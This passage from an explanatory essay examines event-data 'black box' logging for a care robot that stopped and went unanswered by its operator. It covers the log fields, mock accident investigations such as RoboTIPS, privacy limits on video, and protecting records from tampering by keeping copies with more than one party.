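| Initiator | Robot | Did a person choose to stop the trip? |
| Trigger | No forward movement for 10 seconds | Did the robot follow its specification? |
| Alert | Light and spoken message on at 20:03:00; request sent to operator at 20:03:00 and shown on her screen at 20:03:01 | Could the operator have known? |
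| Acknowledgement | None by 20:33:00; care service alerted | Did anyone take over? |

The old mode shows that the operator wasn't driving, so she can't be blamed for bad driving. The initiator and trigger show that the robot stopped as its maker intended. If the resident had said "stop", the record would list a different initiator and the investigation would proceed differently.

The alert needs two timestamps because sending a request does not prove that it arrived. Here the request was on the operator's screen within a second, so a faulty software update cannot have blocked it. Without the second timestamp, the investigator would look at the update and the network first.

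The maker should also have the robot record "none" when nobody answers, because an empty field could mean either that nobody acknowledged the request or that the recorder had failed. The event data recorder rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, address a similar problem by requiring the recorder to log sensor failures.

The robot could not detect whether the operator was busy or had left her desk, so the entry does not settle the case. The care service's records of what she did with the other nine robots between 20:03 and 20:33 can settle it, but only if the service's clock agrees with the robot's. If the clocks differ by a few minutes, an operator who was busy when the request arrived could appear to have been idle.

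A log of mode changes also leaves out accidents in which the mode stays the same. If the robot mistook the resident's foot for a shadow and kept going, the log would have no entry. To find out what happened, the investigator would need sensor readings and perhaps a picture.

### Mock accident investigations

The black box work came out of RoboTIPS, a British research project that also set out to test its ideas through role-play. Researchers stage an accident with a robot, and volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators, who use interviews and the robot's records to work out what happened.

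The organisers of a staged accident, unlike investigators of a real one, already know the correct finding, so they can check whether teams reach it. The care robot's maker could stage the missed dose in three versions, one for each possible finding, and give some teams the robot's log and others only the interviews. If the teams with the log could not tell an operator who was busy from one who had left her desk, the maker would learn, before anyone was hurt, that it had to add the care service's records.

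The method is better at finding missing fields than at predicting how a real investigation would go. A volunteer playing the operator has no job to lose and little reason to hide anything. In a real case, lawyers may also advise companies to hand over as little as possible, and a role-play would have to include that deliberately.

### Privacy and control of the records

The draft standard for the black box has optional fields for camera pictures and sound clips, which raise a privacy problem for a care robot that works in a bedroom. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with privacy, and their hypothetical cleaning robot records no personal data. The care robot can't avoid recording some, because even a list of mode changes shows when the resident takes her medicine and how often she is in bed by eight.

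The list is still far less intrusive than video. It also takes less space: if the robot changes mode ten times a day and each entry takes 300 characters, a year of entries is smaller than four camera pictures of the size in the draft's sample log. The maker can therefore keep every mode change for years and set much stricter limits on keeping pictures.

The care robot could limit how much video it keeps by working like an event data recorder, which continually overwrites recent data in temporary memory and saves it only when something happens. The robot could hold the last 30 seconds of video and save it after a collision or a "stop" command. If it doesn't detect that it has hit somebody, it won't save the video, so the resident and the operator should each have a button to save it manually.

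The log could also protect operators from unfair blame, for example by recording that an operator had ten requests waiting when a dose went missing. But a manager could use it to rank staff by how fast they answer, and an operator who knows this may restart a robot before she has looked properly. The care service could agree with its staff to use individual response times only when investigating incidents.

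The maker usually controls the data and is often a suspect when something goes wrong. For example, 1X builds NEO, employs the expert and holds recordings of the sessions, so if an expert broke something, the owner would depend on 1X for the evidence. In many of the driverless car cases described by the IEEE Standards Association, investigators got the recorder data because somebody chose to share it.

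The black box draft would not stop a maker from altering a record. It gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic type, which catches accidental damage, but someone who changed "robot" to "operator" in the initiator field could calculate a new code to match.

As a simple precaution, the robot can send each mode entry to the maker and the care service at the same time and keep a third copy itself. Anyone who wanted to rewrite the record would then have to change all three copies. The resident should be able to read the entries about her own home, in ordinary words, without asking the maker's permission. If the medicine never came, her daughter could learn why, and whom to phone first, from an entry such as "stopped at 8.03, asked for help, nobody answered".
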